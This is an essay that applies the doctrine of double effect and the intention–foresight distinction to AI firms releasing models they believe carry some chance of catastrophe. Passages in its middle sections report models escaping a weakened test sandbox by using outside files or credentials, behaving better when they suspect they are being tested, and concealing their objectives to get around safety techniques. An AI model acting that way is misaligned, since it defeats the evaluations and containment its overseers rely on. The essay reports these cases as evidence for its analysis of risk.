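# Double effect and foreseen harm in commercial AI development

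## What is the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it?

The doctrine of double effect is a principle in moral philosophy that a person may sometimes cause a serious harm as a foreseen side effect of pursuing something good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm on purpose. The "double effect" is the pair of results, the good one the person aims at and the harmful one they foresee. Catholic theologians developed the idea, mostly to deal with questions about killing, and it later spread to secular ethics, medicine and law. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, Chief Justice William Rehnquist invoked it in a 1997 US Supreme Court opinion to defend giving dying patients painkillers that might shorten their lives.

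The standard example compares two bomber pilots. The terror bomber drops his bombs on civilians because their deaths will weaken the enemy's will to fight. The tactical bomber attacks a military target, such as a munitions factory, knowing that people who live nearby will die. Both raids kill the same number of civilians, and the pilots are equally certain of this in advance. Most people still judge that the terror bomber does wrong and that the tactical bomber may be acting permissibly. The number of deaths can't explain this difference, so defenders of the doctrine explain it by the role the deaths play in each pilot's plan.

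An *end* is what someone ultimately wants to achieve. A *means* is anything their plan relies on to achieve it, and a *side effect* is any other result of the action. The terror bomber's end is an enemy surrender, and his means is the deaths of civilians. The tactical bomber may want the same surrender, but his means is the destruction of a factory, and the civilian deaths are a side effect. Someone *intends* a harm, in the relevant sense, if the harm is one of their ends or means.

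A person can intend a harm without wanting it. Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, gives the case of a spy who kills his girlfriend because she has found out who he really is. He deeply regrets her death, but he still intends it. On Moschella's account, someone who intends an outcome has failed if it doesn't come about. Suppose every civilian had left town the night before a bombing raid. A tactical bomber, who aims at a military target and foresees civilian deaths, would be relieved, and his raid would still have worked. A terror bomber, who aims to kill civilians, would have failed.

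On her account, certainty makes no difference to whether a harm is intended, so a pilot can be sure that people will die and still not intend it. (Philosophers disagree about whether harms very closely connected to the means are intended, which they call the closeness problem.) *Foreseeing* a harm can also mean knowing only that it might happen, as when a company worries about a disaster. The bomber cases assume certainty, so applying a verdict about them to risks requires an argument.

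### From Aquinas to the four conditions

Historians usually trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas, the thirteenth-century theologian, who asked in his *Summa Theologica* whether a private person may kill an attacker. Augustine had thought not. Aquinas begins his answer by observing that one act can have two effects, only one of which the person intends (the text is available in English as *Whether it is lawful to kill a man in self-defense?* at CCEL, an online library of Christian texts). Someone who fights off an attacker may save his own life and kill the other man. He intends to save his life, and in Aquinas's view a person's intention determines what kind of act it is morally, so the act is lawful.

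Aquinas then limits the permission. A defender who uses more force than he needs acts unlawfully, however good his intention. He also may not intend to kill unless he holds public authority, as a soldier does, and kills for the public good.

Scholars dispute whether this passage contains the modern doctrine because they disagree about what Aquinas meant by "intend". The Jesuit theologian Vicente Alonso argued in 1937 that Aquinas used the word only for a person's ultimate goal. On that reading, a defender may choose the attacker's death as a means to his own safety, which the modern doctrine rules out. Mangan replied in *An Historical Analysis of the Principle of Double Effect* (1949) that the same passage allows a soldier to "intend" killing only for the sake of the common good. The killing there is a means, so the word must cover means too. This is a good argument from the text, but it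 hasn't settled the question. *Reevaluating Double Effect* (Rovie, 2006) follows the idea from Aquinas to Jean Pierre Gury, who applied it to all of moral theology in the mid-nineteenth century, and concludes that today's version differs a good deal from what Aquinas wrote.

The modern doctrine can stand or fall without Aquinas. Mangan gave it the form that philosophers still quote. A person may do something that he foresees will have a good and a bad effect if four conditions hold at the same time:

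1. The action is good in itself, or at least neutral. A good result doesn't rescue an act that was wrong to begin with.
2. The person intends the good effect and does not intend the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not what produces the good effect. The terror bomber fails here, because the enemy loses heart only through the civilian deaths.
4. The person has a "proportionately grave reason" for permitting the bad effect. Wrecking one lorry would not justify flattening a village.

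If intending a harm includes intending it as a means, the ban on producing the good effect through the bad one adds little to the ban on intending the bad one, and Mangan notes that some authors use only two or three conditions. He also warns against treating the list of conditions as a formula, and says that moralists who apply it to identical cases frequently reach opposite conclusions. Much of that disagreement is probably about whether the reason for acting is grave enough, since Mangan's wording provides no way to measure that.

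Mangan's list doesn't state that a person who can get the good effect without the bad one should do so. The *New Catholic Encyclopedia* includes this requirement in its own version of the conditions. Suppose the tactical bomber could destroy the factory equally well at noon, when the streets are full, or at night, when they are empty. He shouldn't choose noon, even if destroying the factory is important enough to justify the harm of a noon raid. In 1977 the political philosopher Michael Walzer went further, arguing that people who cause harm as a side effect must accept extra risk themselves, or give up some of the benefit, to reduce that harm. A pilot might have to fly lower and face more anti-aircraft fire to hit fewer houses.

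Aquinas applies a similar minimising requirement to accidental killing, in the article that follows the one on self-defence. If a man's lawful occupation causes a death, he is guilty only if he failed to take due care. Modern humanitarian law applies the same idea to armies, which must take all feasible precautions and give effective warning where circumstances permit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that the tactical bomber in philosophers' examples never seems to have a duty to warn anybody. Leaving out this duty is a defect in the example, because it makes a foreseen killing look acceptable once the target is valuable enough.

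### Absolute and non-absolute versions

In traditional Catholic applications, the ban on intentionally killing an innocent person is absolute, so the terror bomber may not go ahead however many lives an early surrender would save. Many secular philosophers who accept the doctrine hold the weaker view that a reason good enough to justify a harm as a side effect might not justify the same harm as a means.

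Suppose each raid would kill 100 civilians. A believer in the weaker version might approve the tactical raid if it saved 300 people, but approve the terror raid only if it saved 100,000. An absolutist could also approve the tactical raid to save 300, but would refuse the terror raid however many people it saved. Both positions weigh foreseen harm against the benefits in much the same way, but only the weaker version also weighs intended harm.

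Some absolutists make an exception for the most extreme cases. In *Right and Wrong* (1978), the legal philosopher Charles Fried defended absolute moral norms, including one against intentionally inflicting physical harm on an innocent person. He held that this norm does not apply to murdering one innocent person to save the rest of humanity from torture and death. In *Persons and Consequences*, a review of Fried's book, Munzer (1979) found this confused and argued that it is more natural to say that the norm still applies but something weightier overrides it. If Munzer is right, Fried's view is closer to the weaker version than it looks, with a very high threshold in place of an absolute ban.

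### Three misreadings

The doctrine of double effect has never implied that a harm is permissible just because nobody intended it, though thinking so is the most common mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example is a doctor who gives a lethal dose of morphine for kidney stones. He may intend only to stop the pain, but it would be absurd to excuse him for that reason. When a harm is a side effect, the objection that it was intended doesn't apply, but the other objections still do, and the person who caused the harm can still be responsible for it.

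Munzer gives a less lurid example, in which Hanson, a witness in a libel trial, holds the only evidence that could save the plaintiff's good name. If Hanson invokes the right to silence, the plaintiff will lose her reputation and have a breakdown, her family will reject her, and her business associates will face ruin. Answering would expose Hanson to, at worst, a minor charge and a short suspended sentence. Hanson doesn't intend the harm to the plaintiff or the others, but Munzer doubts that the doctrine would permit the silence, because avoiding a minor charge is hardly a grave enough reason for so much harm.

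Another mistake is to confuse the doctrine with the separate distinction between *doing* harm and *allowing* it. Many people think, perhaps rightly, that drowning someone is worse than failing to rescue him. But both bombers do harm, so this distinction does not separate their cases. A person can also intend a harm that he only allows, like an heir who lets his rich uncle drown because he wants the inheritance. And someone can allow a harm without intending it, like a lifeguard who swims towards five people and so leaves a sixth to drown. Writers blur the two distinctions when they compare a harm that someone intends and causes with one that someone foresees and only allows. Either difference could explain why we judge the two cases differently.

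Under double effect, it can be permissible to harm someone as a means to a good end. A surgeon amputates a leg to save a life, and a dentist probes a tooth and uses the patient's pain to locate the problem. Both may regret the harm, but neither does anything wrong. Where people accept an absolute ban, it covers particular grave harms, such as killing the innocent. The surgeon's patient also benefits from the operation and has normally agreed to it, whereas the terror bomber's victims get no benefit and gave no consent. So the doctrine can't rest on the idea that anyone who intends a harm has an ugly attitude. It addresses people who already have good ends and want to know what they may do to achieve them.

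### Why anyone believes it

Many people find the examples convincing. The bombers are the strongest pair, but some of the others are now less persuasive. A common textbook example contrasts a doctor who gives morphine to kill a dying patient with one who gives the same dose for pain and foresees an earlier death, but specialists in palliative care say that opioids rarely hasten death when doctors use them properly. The philosopher Uwe Steinhoff, whose criticism Moschella sets out to answer, objects to the method of comparing paired cases. He thinks the standard pairs differ in more than intention, and that the difference in verdicts disappears once everything else is equal. Cases alone won't settle this dispute, so defenders of the doctrine have looked for a reason why the distinction matters.

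One reason concerns character. *Intention, Character, and Double Effect* argues that people have a closer relation to the effects they intend than to those they merely foresee. Moschella makes a similar argument from the natural-law tradition, which grounds morality in basic human goods such as life, health and friendship. On this view, someone who chooses a thing, even regretfully and only as a means, sets his will on it and makes it part of who he is. The terror bomber, unlike the tactical bomber, has made killing civilians his project. This seems right about the two pilots, but it is less obvious why the difference should matter to the people they bomb.

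Moschella also argues that the strictest rules should govern what a person chooses, because the choice is entirely up to him, while its effects depend on outside causes and other people's decisions. This argument is somewhat persuasive when effects are uncertain, but much less so when a pilot knows exactly what his bombs will do to the houses next to the factory.

The argument that matters most for large organisations is about what a categorical rule can cover. A rule is categorical if no good result can excuse breaking it. If "do no harm" were categorical and covered every harm a person foresees, Moschella argues, nobody could obey it. Someone who turns down dinner with friends to finish a paper foresees that the friendship may suffer a little, but if she went to dinner, the paper would suffer. Every choice sets back something of value, so a rule against all foreseen harm would forbid acting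 at all. Therefore, either "do no harm" is not categorical, or it is categorical only for intended harms.

Fried treats the norm against physical harm as absolute when the harm is intended. When the harm is unintended, the norm "switches out of its absolute mode" and gives way to balancing. According to Munzer, this distinction rests on Fried's view of persons. Fried thought that if people had to answer for all the consequences of their actions, however remote in space or time, they would lose any sense of themselves as distinct individuals and become instruments for adding up everyone's happiness. Making the norm absolute only for intended harm limits what each person must answer for absolutely.

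Munzer complains, fairly, that Fried never explains why the norm should apply differently at this point. The argument from impossibility shows that an absolute rule can't cover every foreseen harm, but not that the line has to fall at intention. One could propose an absolute ban on knowingly causing deaths, whether as a means or as a side effect. Most private individuals would never break it, because side-effect killings are far rarer in ordinary life than harms like spoiled friendships.

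Foreseen but unintended harms are not rare in large institutions. A car maker knows that some of its cars will kill people, and a road authority knows the same about a new motorway. A ban on knowingly contributing to any death would shut both down. The argument for distinguishing foreseen from intended harm is therefore most convincing for large institutions such as technology companies, and it would be a mistake to dismiss it there.

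But it supports weighing rather than a flat prohibition, and the result can go against the person doing the weighing. Fried himself thought that once someone has finished weighing, it is wrong not to follow the result. Munzer concludes that if the balance goes against an action that causes unintended harm, going ahead is wrong even without any bad intention.

### The question about AI firms

Philosophers have mostly applied the doctrine of double effect to war and medicine. *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business* (2020) applies it to commerce, including payday lending, market competition and imposing risk on other people. The doctrine would have to be extended further to cover a company that builds advanced AI. Such a company may pursue profit or more capable systems while foreseeing some chance of catastrophe, meaning mass death or, at worst, human extinction. Does the fact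 that the company isn't aiming at catastrophe lower the moral bar for going ahead?

Someone who answers yes could be making either of two claims. The modest claim is that a foreseen harm is *easier* to justify than the same harm would be if the company intended it. Anyone who accepts the doctrine accepts this, at least for grave harms like killing. The stronger claim is that a foreseen harm is *easy* to justify, so a company that plainly doesn't want a catastrophe has little left to justify. None of the versions above supports the stronger claim. In the invented figures, the tactical raid needed far less to justify it than the terror raid did, but it still had to save 300 people to justify killing 100.

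## What catastrophic harms do AI firms foresee?

The doctrine of double effect applies to an AI firm only if the firm foresees a harm. Leaders of several firms have said publicly that AI could kill enormous numbers of people, and some have said it could end civilisation. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has been unusually open about these fears, so outsiders know more about its beliefs than about its competitors'. Its openness doesn't mean its models are more dangerous.

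### Warnings from the firms' leaders

In 2023 hundreds of researchers and public figures signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which calls for making the reduction of extinction risk from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Their signatures show that they were aware of the risk, but not how likely they thought it was, because the statement gives no probability.

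Amodei has put the chance that "something goes really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). The paper also quotes Altman, who in 2015, the year he co-founded OpenAI, called superintelligence (AI far smarter than humans) "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and Elon Musk, who in 2017, six years before he started xAI, called AI a fundamental risk to civilisation. Scher and his colleagues want governments to stop anyone building superintelligence, so they naturally chose alarming quotations. Altman's and Musk's remarks are old, which makes them weak evidence of what either man believes today, but they show that both started AI companies after concluding that AI might be a threat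 to humanity.

Journalists often describe Amodei's figure too narrowly. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, calls it Amodei's probability that AI destroys humanity, but his own words also cover a disaster that wrecks a civilisation and leaves survivors.

The warnings became more urgent in September 2026, when the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke out about AI's risks, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). In an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI should advance only at a rate that lets safety practices stay ahead of what the models can do, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). The same month, he warned that within six to twelve months AI might be able to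 lead a swarm of agents that could take over the entire internet.

A senior Anthropic employee has also estimated the risk. *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'* (McGreevy, 2026) reports that an employee resigned and accused the company of reckless development. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people want), agreed with his former colleague about the danger and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. The State of AI, a news site, quotes him saying that Anthropic does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". This is one employee's opinion, not a company forecast, but it would be hard for Anthropic to argue that nobody there had foreseen the danger.

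Google DeepMind and Meta have mostly discussed catastrophe in technical documents. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) covers harms serious enough to damage humanity as a whole, and Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* (2025) covers catastrophic outcomes from cyberattacks and from chemical and biological weapons. Companies tend to say less about catastrophe in their ordinary publications. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues searched the public documents of 200 of the world's largest listed companies for acknowledgements of AI risks. Among those that develop general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination and only 15% acknowledged misalignment, the failure of an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intended. The study excludes OpenAI and Anthropic because they weren't listed at the time. Saeri and colleagues also point out that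 a company may recognise a risk and choose not to disclose it.

### Ratings for particular models

OpenAI said in *Path to Astra*, a post published on 1 September 2026, that GPT-6 Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in its safety framework. The rating measures the model's capabilities, not the likelihood that it will cause deaths.

Anthropic rates the likelihood of catastrophic harm in words. Early in 2026 it judged the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would act on its own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe "very low but not negligible". On 1 September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic said it had become less certain after incidents in which models misbehaved during cybersecurity tests. It kept the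 "low" rating three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. In the same document, Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help people make known chemical and biological weapons, but not novel ones.

The rating hadn't changed by November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Anthropic had put Mythos 5.2 through more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Most of the scenarios were impossible to solve without escaping. Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of them, against 39% for Mythos 5. Some of this improvement may have come from the model behaving better because it suspected it was being tested, a suspicion it voiced more often than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic accepts that this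 makes the model's behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

Outside checks don't settle the matter. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, examined Opus 5.5 before its release, but only to find out how much it could speed up AI research. It did not try to assess alignment. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who reads these documents closely, tentatively agrees that the misalignment risk is low, but in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* he complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then decides by feel.

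When Anthropic calls a risk "low" without giving a number, readers can't tell how likely the company thinks the harm is. People might reasonably call a 1 in 20 chance of losing a bet low and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a city high. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) likewise grades its main claims with phrases such as "somewhat unlikely" and "very unlikely".

A "low" rating can be consistent with Amodei's 10–25%, because the rating covers particular models over a short period, while Amodei was talking about the whole technology, including whatever his competitors build. A firm could honestly rate every release as low-risk and still believe that the series of releases is leading to catastrophe, just as a smoker can truthfully say that each cigarette carries a low risk and that smoking will probably kill him. A firm therefore can't use its latest model's rating to justify the whole programme.

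### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's prospectus, the document a US company must file before it first sells shares to the public, came out on 26 October 2026. In it, the company warned that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", especially if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. Nolan highlights two other admissions. Anthropic said its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, so it may become less able to measure their alignment. It also said the insurance industry as a whole may be unable to cover the damage from a catastrophic incident.

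Anthropic's prospectus is good evidence that the company knows a catastrophe is possible, but poor evidence of how likely it thinks one is. Companies routinely list every danger they can think of, as the finance professor Jay Ritter notes in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, and a company that warns investors about a danger is harder to sue over it later. But firms also want people to buy their shares, which gives them a reason to understate the risks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, finds that the prospectus mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger.

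According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic says that it regularly makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release, and that it can't guarantee its safeguards will be adequate. This admission is harder to dismiss as boilerplate because it describes a company that releases models knowing it may have made a mistake.

### What the firms are aiming at

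No firm's stated aims include causing deaths. OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity, and Google DeepMind says it wants to build AI responsibly for humanity's benefit. Mark Zuckerberg wants Meta to bring "personal superintelligence" to everyone. Musk set up xAI to "understand the universe", though he has also suggested that he joined the AI race because it would happen without him.

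Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). Its founders told investors that they had started it largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. They hope for benefits including cures for diseases and higher productivity across the economy, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. On 30 November 2026, while announcing a precautionary delay to the company's next big training run, Amodei wrote that he remained committed to a future of abundance and of medical and scientific wonders, and that reaching it would take extreme caution, according to HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic*.

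Anthropic also has a lot of money at stake. It took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*, and CBS News reports that investors were expected to value it at more than $1 trillion. Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that the company's central business plan is to have AI models build better AI models, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. Outsiders can't easily tell how much a firm is motivated by its mission and how much by money. The difference may not matter much to the question of intention, because a firm that cared only about revenue would have no reason to want a catastrophe either.

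### Four states of mind

"Foreseeing" a catastrophe can mean several things. One is *expecting* it, or thinking it will probably happen. The bomber pilots in the standard examples expect deaths. AI firms expect some harms in this sense. Anthropic notes in its prospectus that criminals have already used AI in high-profile cyberattacks, and nobody supposes they will stop. But no leading firm has said it expects a catastrophe.

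A firm might instead *know of a substantial chance* of the harm while thinking that it probably won't happen. Amodei's estimate of 10–25% fits this case. Whether a chance counts as substantial depends on how bad the harm would be. A 1 in 1,000 chance of rain is no reason to cancel a picnic, but an airline would be reckless to fly a plane that it believed had the same chance of crashing.

Or a firm might be *uncertain*, with no confident view of how likely the harm is. Anthropic gave increased uncertainty as its reason for raising its rating in September. Being uncertain is different from thinking the harm is unlikely, although firms may be tempted to treat the two as the same. A firm that has tried hard to measure a risk and failed is in a better moral position than one that avoided finding out.

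Finally, a firm might *deny* that there is any real chance of the harm. The best-known sceptic is Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist. In *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019), he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that people confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, which humans evolved but engineers have no need to build into machines. LeCun also doubts that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, can reach human-level intelligence. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he thinks the biggest danger is that a few organisations will control AI, because AI will mediate all the information people receive.

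LeCun and Zador's argument is a good reply to anyone who assumes that clever machines will want power, but a weaker reply to the dangers that the firms now describe. A terrorist could use a model to make a weapon even if the model had no desire for power. Scher and colleagues argue that AI systems could also wipe people out as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. LeCun himself fears the concentration of power, which the experts whose judgements Saeri and colleagues used ranked among the most severe AI risks. So a firm that agreed with him completely would still foresee a large harm, though not an AI takeover.

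If a firm sincerely believes that its model can't cause a catastrophe, then it doesn't foresee one, and double effect doesn't apply. The firm may still be negligent if it *should* have known about the danger, because negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, which includes trying to find out what might go wrong. Aquinas applied the same test of reasonable care to accidental killing.

A person can sincerely believe that something is safe and still be negligent. In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the philosopher W. K. Clifford imagined a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea in an old, badly built ship. He doubts that it is safe, but repairs would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts. The ship sinks and he collects the insurance. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths even though his belief was sincere, because he had stifled his doubts instead of investigating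 them. An AI firm that stands to make billions from a release has the same incentive to reassure itself.

A firm that, unlike the shipowner, has studied the arguments, tested its models and concluded that the danger is negligible may be right, or may have made an honest mistake. But it does need to have investigated the danger first. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction, assuming that AI comes to outperform people at every task. Most respondents gave a lower figure, so the survey doesn't prove the sceptics wrong, but 38% is too many experts to ignore. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that the safety researcher Paul Christiano warned in September 2026 of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control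 in the very near term. If a firm could escape blame by never looking into such warnings, Anthropic would be morally worse off for having published its risk reports, which can't be right.

### A standard case

Real firms differ in what they believe, and their statements are often vague, so an invented case with clear beliefs is helpful. Suppose a firm plans to release a new model to make a profit. It believes the release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a million deaths, and it would be glad if none occurred.

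The firm in this standard case doesn't expect anyone to die, but it is sure of the odds and acknowledges them. Its estimate is far below Amodei's, and a million deaths would be terrible but far short of extinction, so one can take the case seriously without accepting the most frightening forecasts. The description doesn't specify whether the public would benefit from the release, whether the firm could have made it safer, or whether a criminal or the model itself would do the killing. Any of these could change the verdict.

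## Is the danger a side effect of a firm's plan or part of it?

What a firm's plan depends on is a better guide to its intentions than what it would be glad to see happen. The firm in the standard case would be glad if its model killed nobody, but that doesn't settle what it intends, because people can intend things they regret, as Moschella's spy did when he killed his girlfriend.

### Asking "Why?" and "How?"

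The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Intention* (1957), defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, uses everyday examples to distinguish this sense from others. If someone asks why you think the cafeteria has french fries, you can answer with evidence, such as a sign saying so. If someone asks why the lights went out, you can answer with a cause, such as a blown fuse. Anscombe was interested in the sense that is answered with a person's reason for acting, as when a lecturer leaves the room because he needs more coffee.

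A person can sometimes reject the question of why he is doing something. Speaks imagines typing at a computer that will crash after a few more keystrokes. If asked why he is typing, he can answer that he is preparing a handout for class. If asked why he is making the computer crash, he can say that he didn't know he was. So he does both with the same keystrokes, but only preparing the handout is intentional.

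A firm that has published an estimate of the risk can't say that it didn't know. But a firm can know that an action might kill people without acting for that reason, and repeatedly asking why it acts can bring out what its reason is. The firm might answer that it is renting so many chips to train a model, training the model to release it, and releasing it to make money. Asking how the firm means to make money gives the same steps in the opposite order. Thompson (1998) points out in *Intention*, an encyclopedia article on Anscombe, that this is the order in which someone reasons from an end to the means.

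In *Recovering the Logic of Double Effect for Business*, Rosemarie Monge and Nien-hê Hsieh turn these questions into a test for companies. The test is to set out the steps of a plan, suppose that the harm never happens, and ask whether any part of the plan fails. If some part fails, the company was counting on the harm and intends it, but if the plan works just as well, the harm is a side effect. This is the same reasoning as in the bombing raid on an empty town, applied to every step of a plan.

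Thompson describes another of Anscombe's examples, in which a shopper goes round a shop with a list and a detective follows him, writing down what he puts in his basket. If the shopper's list doesn't match the basket, he changes what is in the basket, whereas the detective would correct his list. A firm's plan is like the shopper's list, and its risk estimate is like the detective's. If a firm predicted that criminals would use its model for a cyberattack and nobody did, it would correct the prediction rather than arrange an attack.

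### Payday loans, a toxin and a bank

Payday lenders make small, expensive loans that fall due on the borrower's next payday. According to Monge and Hsieh, borrowers who take out eleven or more loans a year pay 75% of the fees. Many of them borrow again because repaying the last loan left them short of money. If every loan carried the same fee and each of these borrowers needed only one, the lender would earn at most about $32 for every $100 it earns now. Its business therefore depends on these customers staying in debt. Monge and Hsieh use double effect to explain why such lending is exploitative.

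The 75% figure shows where the money comes from, but not what anybody planned. A lender could reply that it only wants repeat customers, as a coffee shop does, and would be just as happy if they enjoyed borrowing. But unlike a coffee shop's regulars, most of the lender's repeat customers would stop coming if they had more money. If the lender knows this and designs its loans so that people struggle to pay them off in one go, it is hard to believe that the debt is only a side effect.

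The same test helps with market competition, which Monge and Hsieh also discuss. Suppose a baker makes better bread, foreseeing that this will put the baker across the road out of business. He doesn't intend to ruin his rival, because he would sell just as much bread if the rival survived by switching to cakes. But if he sells bread below cost until the rival closes, planning to raise his prices afterwards, he does intend to ruin him, because the plan fails unless the rival closes.

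In another of their cases, a researcher puts a low dose of a toxin in the water to find out whether people can drink it safely. If nobody falls ill, he learns that they can and his study succeeds, so he doesn't intend to make anyone ill. But he learns nothing unless people drink the water and run the risk. Monge and Hsieh conclude that he intends the risk but not the harm.

Monge and Hsieh reach the same conclusion about a bank that takes risks because taxpayers will bear the losses. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a bank can make a bet with an even chance of winning $60 million or losing $80 million. On average the bet loses $10 million, so a bank that had to cover its own losses would turn it down. Now suppose the bank's shareholders can lose only the first $20 million, and taxpayers will cover the rest. The shareholders then gain $20 million on average, and the taxpayers lose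 $30 million. The bank doesn't need taxpayers to pay anything, since its best outcome is to win, but the bet is worth making only if they are liable for its losses.

This conclusion is more convincing about the researcher than about the bank. If the bet were certain to win, the taxpayers would be safe and the bank would be better off. So the bank needs someone else to be liable if it loses, but it doesn't need the danger itself. The researcher does, because his study requires people to drink something that might hurt them.

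The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also separates intending a risk from intending a harm, but it counts more risks as intended. Its example is a surgeon who performs a dangerous operation on a patient who would otherwise certainly die. According to the encyclopedia, the surgeon doesn't intend to kill the patient but does intend to impose a risk of death, because replacing certain death with a lower risk is how he tries to save the patient. Under Monge and Hsieh's test, he doesn't intend the risk either, since a perfectly safe operation would have suited him even better. Their test seems the better guide. If choosing a risky option were enough for intending the risk, everyone who drives to work would intend the risk of a crash, and every AI firm that knowingly released a risky model would intend the risk it posed.

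### Acting because of a harm

The philosopher Frances Kamm thinks tests of this kind classify some unintended harms as intended. *Failures of Just War Theory* (Kamm 2004) describes a common version, the Counterfactual Test, which counts a harm as intended if, without the harm, the agent would have a reason not to act.

*The Loop Case and Kamm's Doctrine of Triple Effect* (Liao, 2008) retells Kamm's counterexample to the Counterfactual Test. Some people want to throw a party to have fun. They know that it will make a big mess and don't want to clean up alone, but they also know that their guests will feel indebted and help. They would call off the party if their guests weren't going to feel indebted, so by the Counterfactual Test they intend to make them feel that way. That seems wrong, because they are throwing the party to have fun. Kamm says that they act *because* their guests will feel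 indebted, not *in order to* make them feel indebted. Her doctrine of triple effect uses this distinction to add a third kind of effect to those that people intend and those that they merely foresee.

Kamm takes three signs from the philosopher Michael Bratman to tell when someone intends an effect. A person who intends something looks for ways to bring it about, tries another way if the first fails, and avoids other plans that would interfere with it. The hosts show none of these signs. For instance, they wouldn't buy more expensive wine to make their guests feel guiltier.

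Under Kamm's distinction, a bank that takes bigger risks because it already has a government guarantee resembles the hosts. It hasn't looked for a way to make taxpayers liable, and it might stop taking the risks if the government withdrew the guarantee. But by Kamm's signs, a bank does intend to make taxpayers liable if it lobbies for a guarantee, or buys up its rivals until it is too big for the government to let it fail.

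Lawrence Masek draws a similar distinction in *Intentions, motives and the doctrine of double effect* (2010). On his strict definition, people intend an effect only if it is their end or they believe it is part of the causal chain leading to their end. He follows Kamm in separating intended effects from those that merely motivate an action, and he thinks the difference matters morally. If the bank wins its bet, taxpayers' money plays no part in producing the profit, so their liability looks like only a motive. But taxpayers' money keeps the bank in business if it loses, so the bank has a conditional plan in which their losses are its means of survival.

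Liao argues that Kamm's signs of intention are too demanding. He imagines that your mortal enemy asks you to pass a tray of nuts at a party, not knowing that it contains some to which he is deathly allergic. You see your chance to kill him and pass the tray. You clearly intend to kill him, even though you had never planned to or looked for a way to do it, and wouldn't try another way if he changed his mind about the nuts. Liao's reply is convincing, and it means that a bank can't clear itself just by pointing out that it never asked for the guarantee.

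Liao also doubts that acting because of a harm is much better than acting in order to cause it. If you invite a very rich friend to an expensive restaurant because you expect him to insist on paying, you are taking advantage of his money, even though you may sincerely want a pleasant evening with him. Kamm answers that, in the party case, the guests only clean up a mess they made themselves, so the hosts end up no better off than if nobody had come. That answer doesn't help the bank, because the taxpayers had nothing to do with the bet and the bank is much better off because they are there.

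### The standard case and three variants

The firm in the standard case trains a model, releases it and sells access to it. Nobody's death is a step in this plan, and neither is the risk of anyone's death. If engineers discovered the day before release that the 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths was really zero, the firm would still go ahead and might even sell more. So, like the tactical bomber and unlike the researcher with the toxin, it intends neither the harm nor the risk.

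Suppose that the firm skips two months of safety testing to beat a competitor to market. It intends to skip the tests, because that is how it saves the time, but it doesn't intend the extra danger, because it would ship just as early if the untested model were perfectly safe. The firm has still behaved worse than the one in the standard case, because it passed up a chance to make the harm less likely. The minimising requirement rules that out whatever the firm intends.

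The firm might also skip the tests because it is afraid of what they would show. Its plan then depends on not knowing, so it intends to stay ignorant, much like Clifford's shipowner. It still doesn't intend anyone to die, but it deserves no credit for having a clear conscience.

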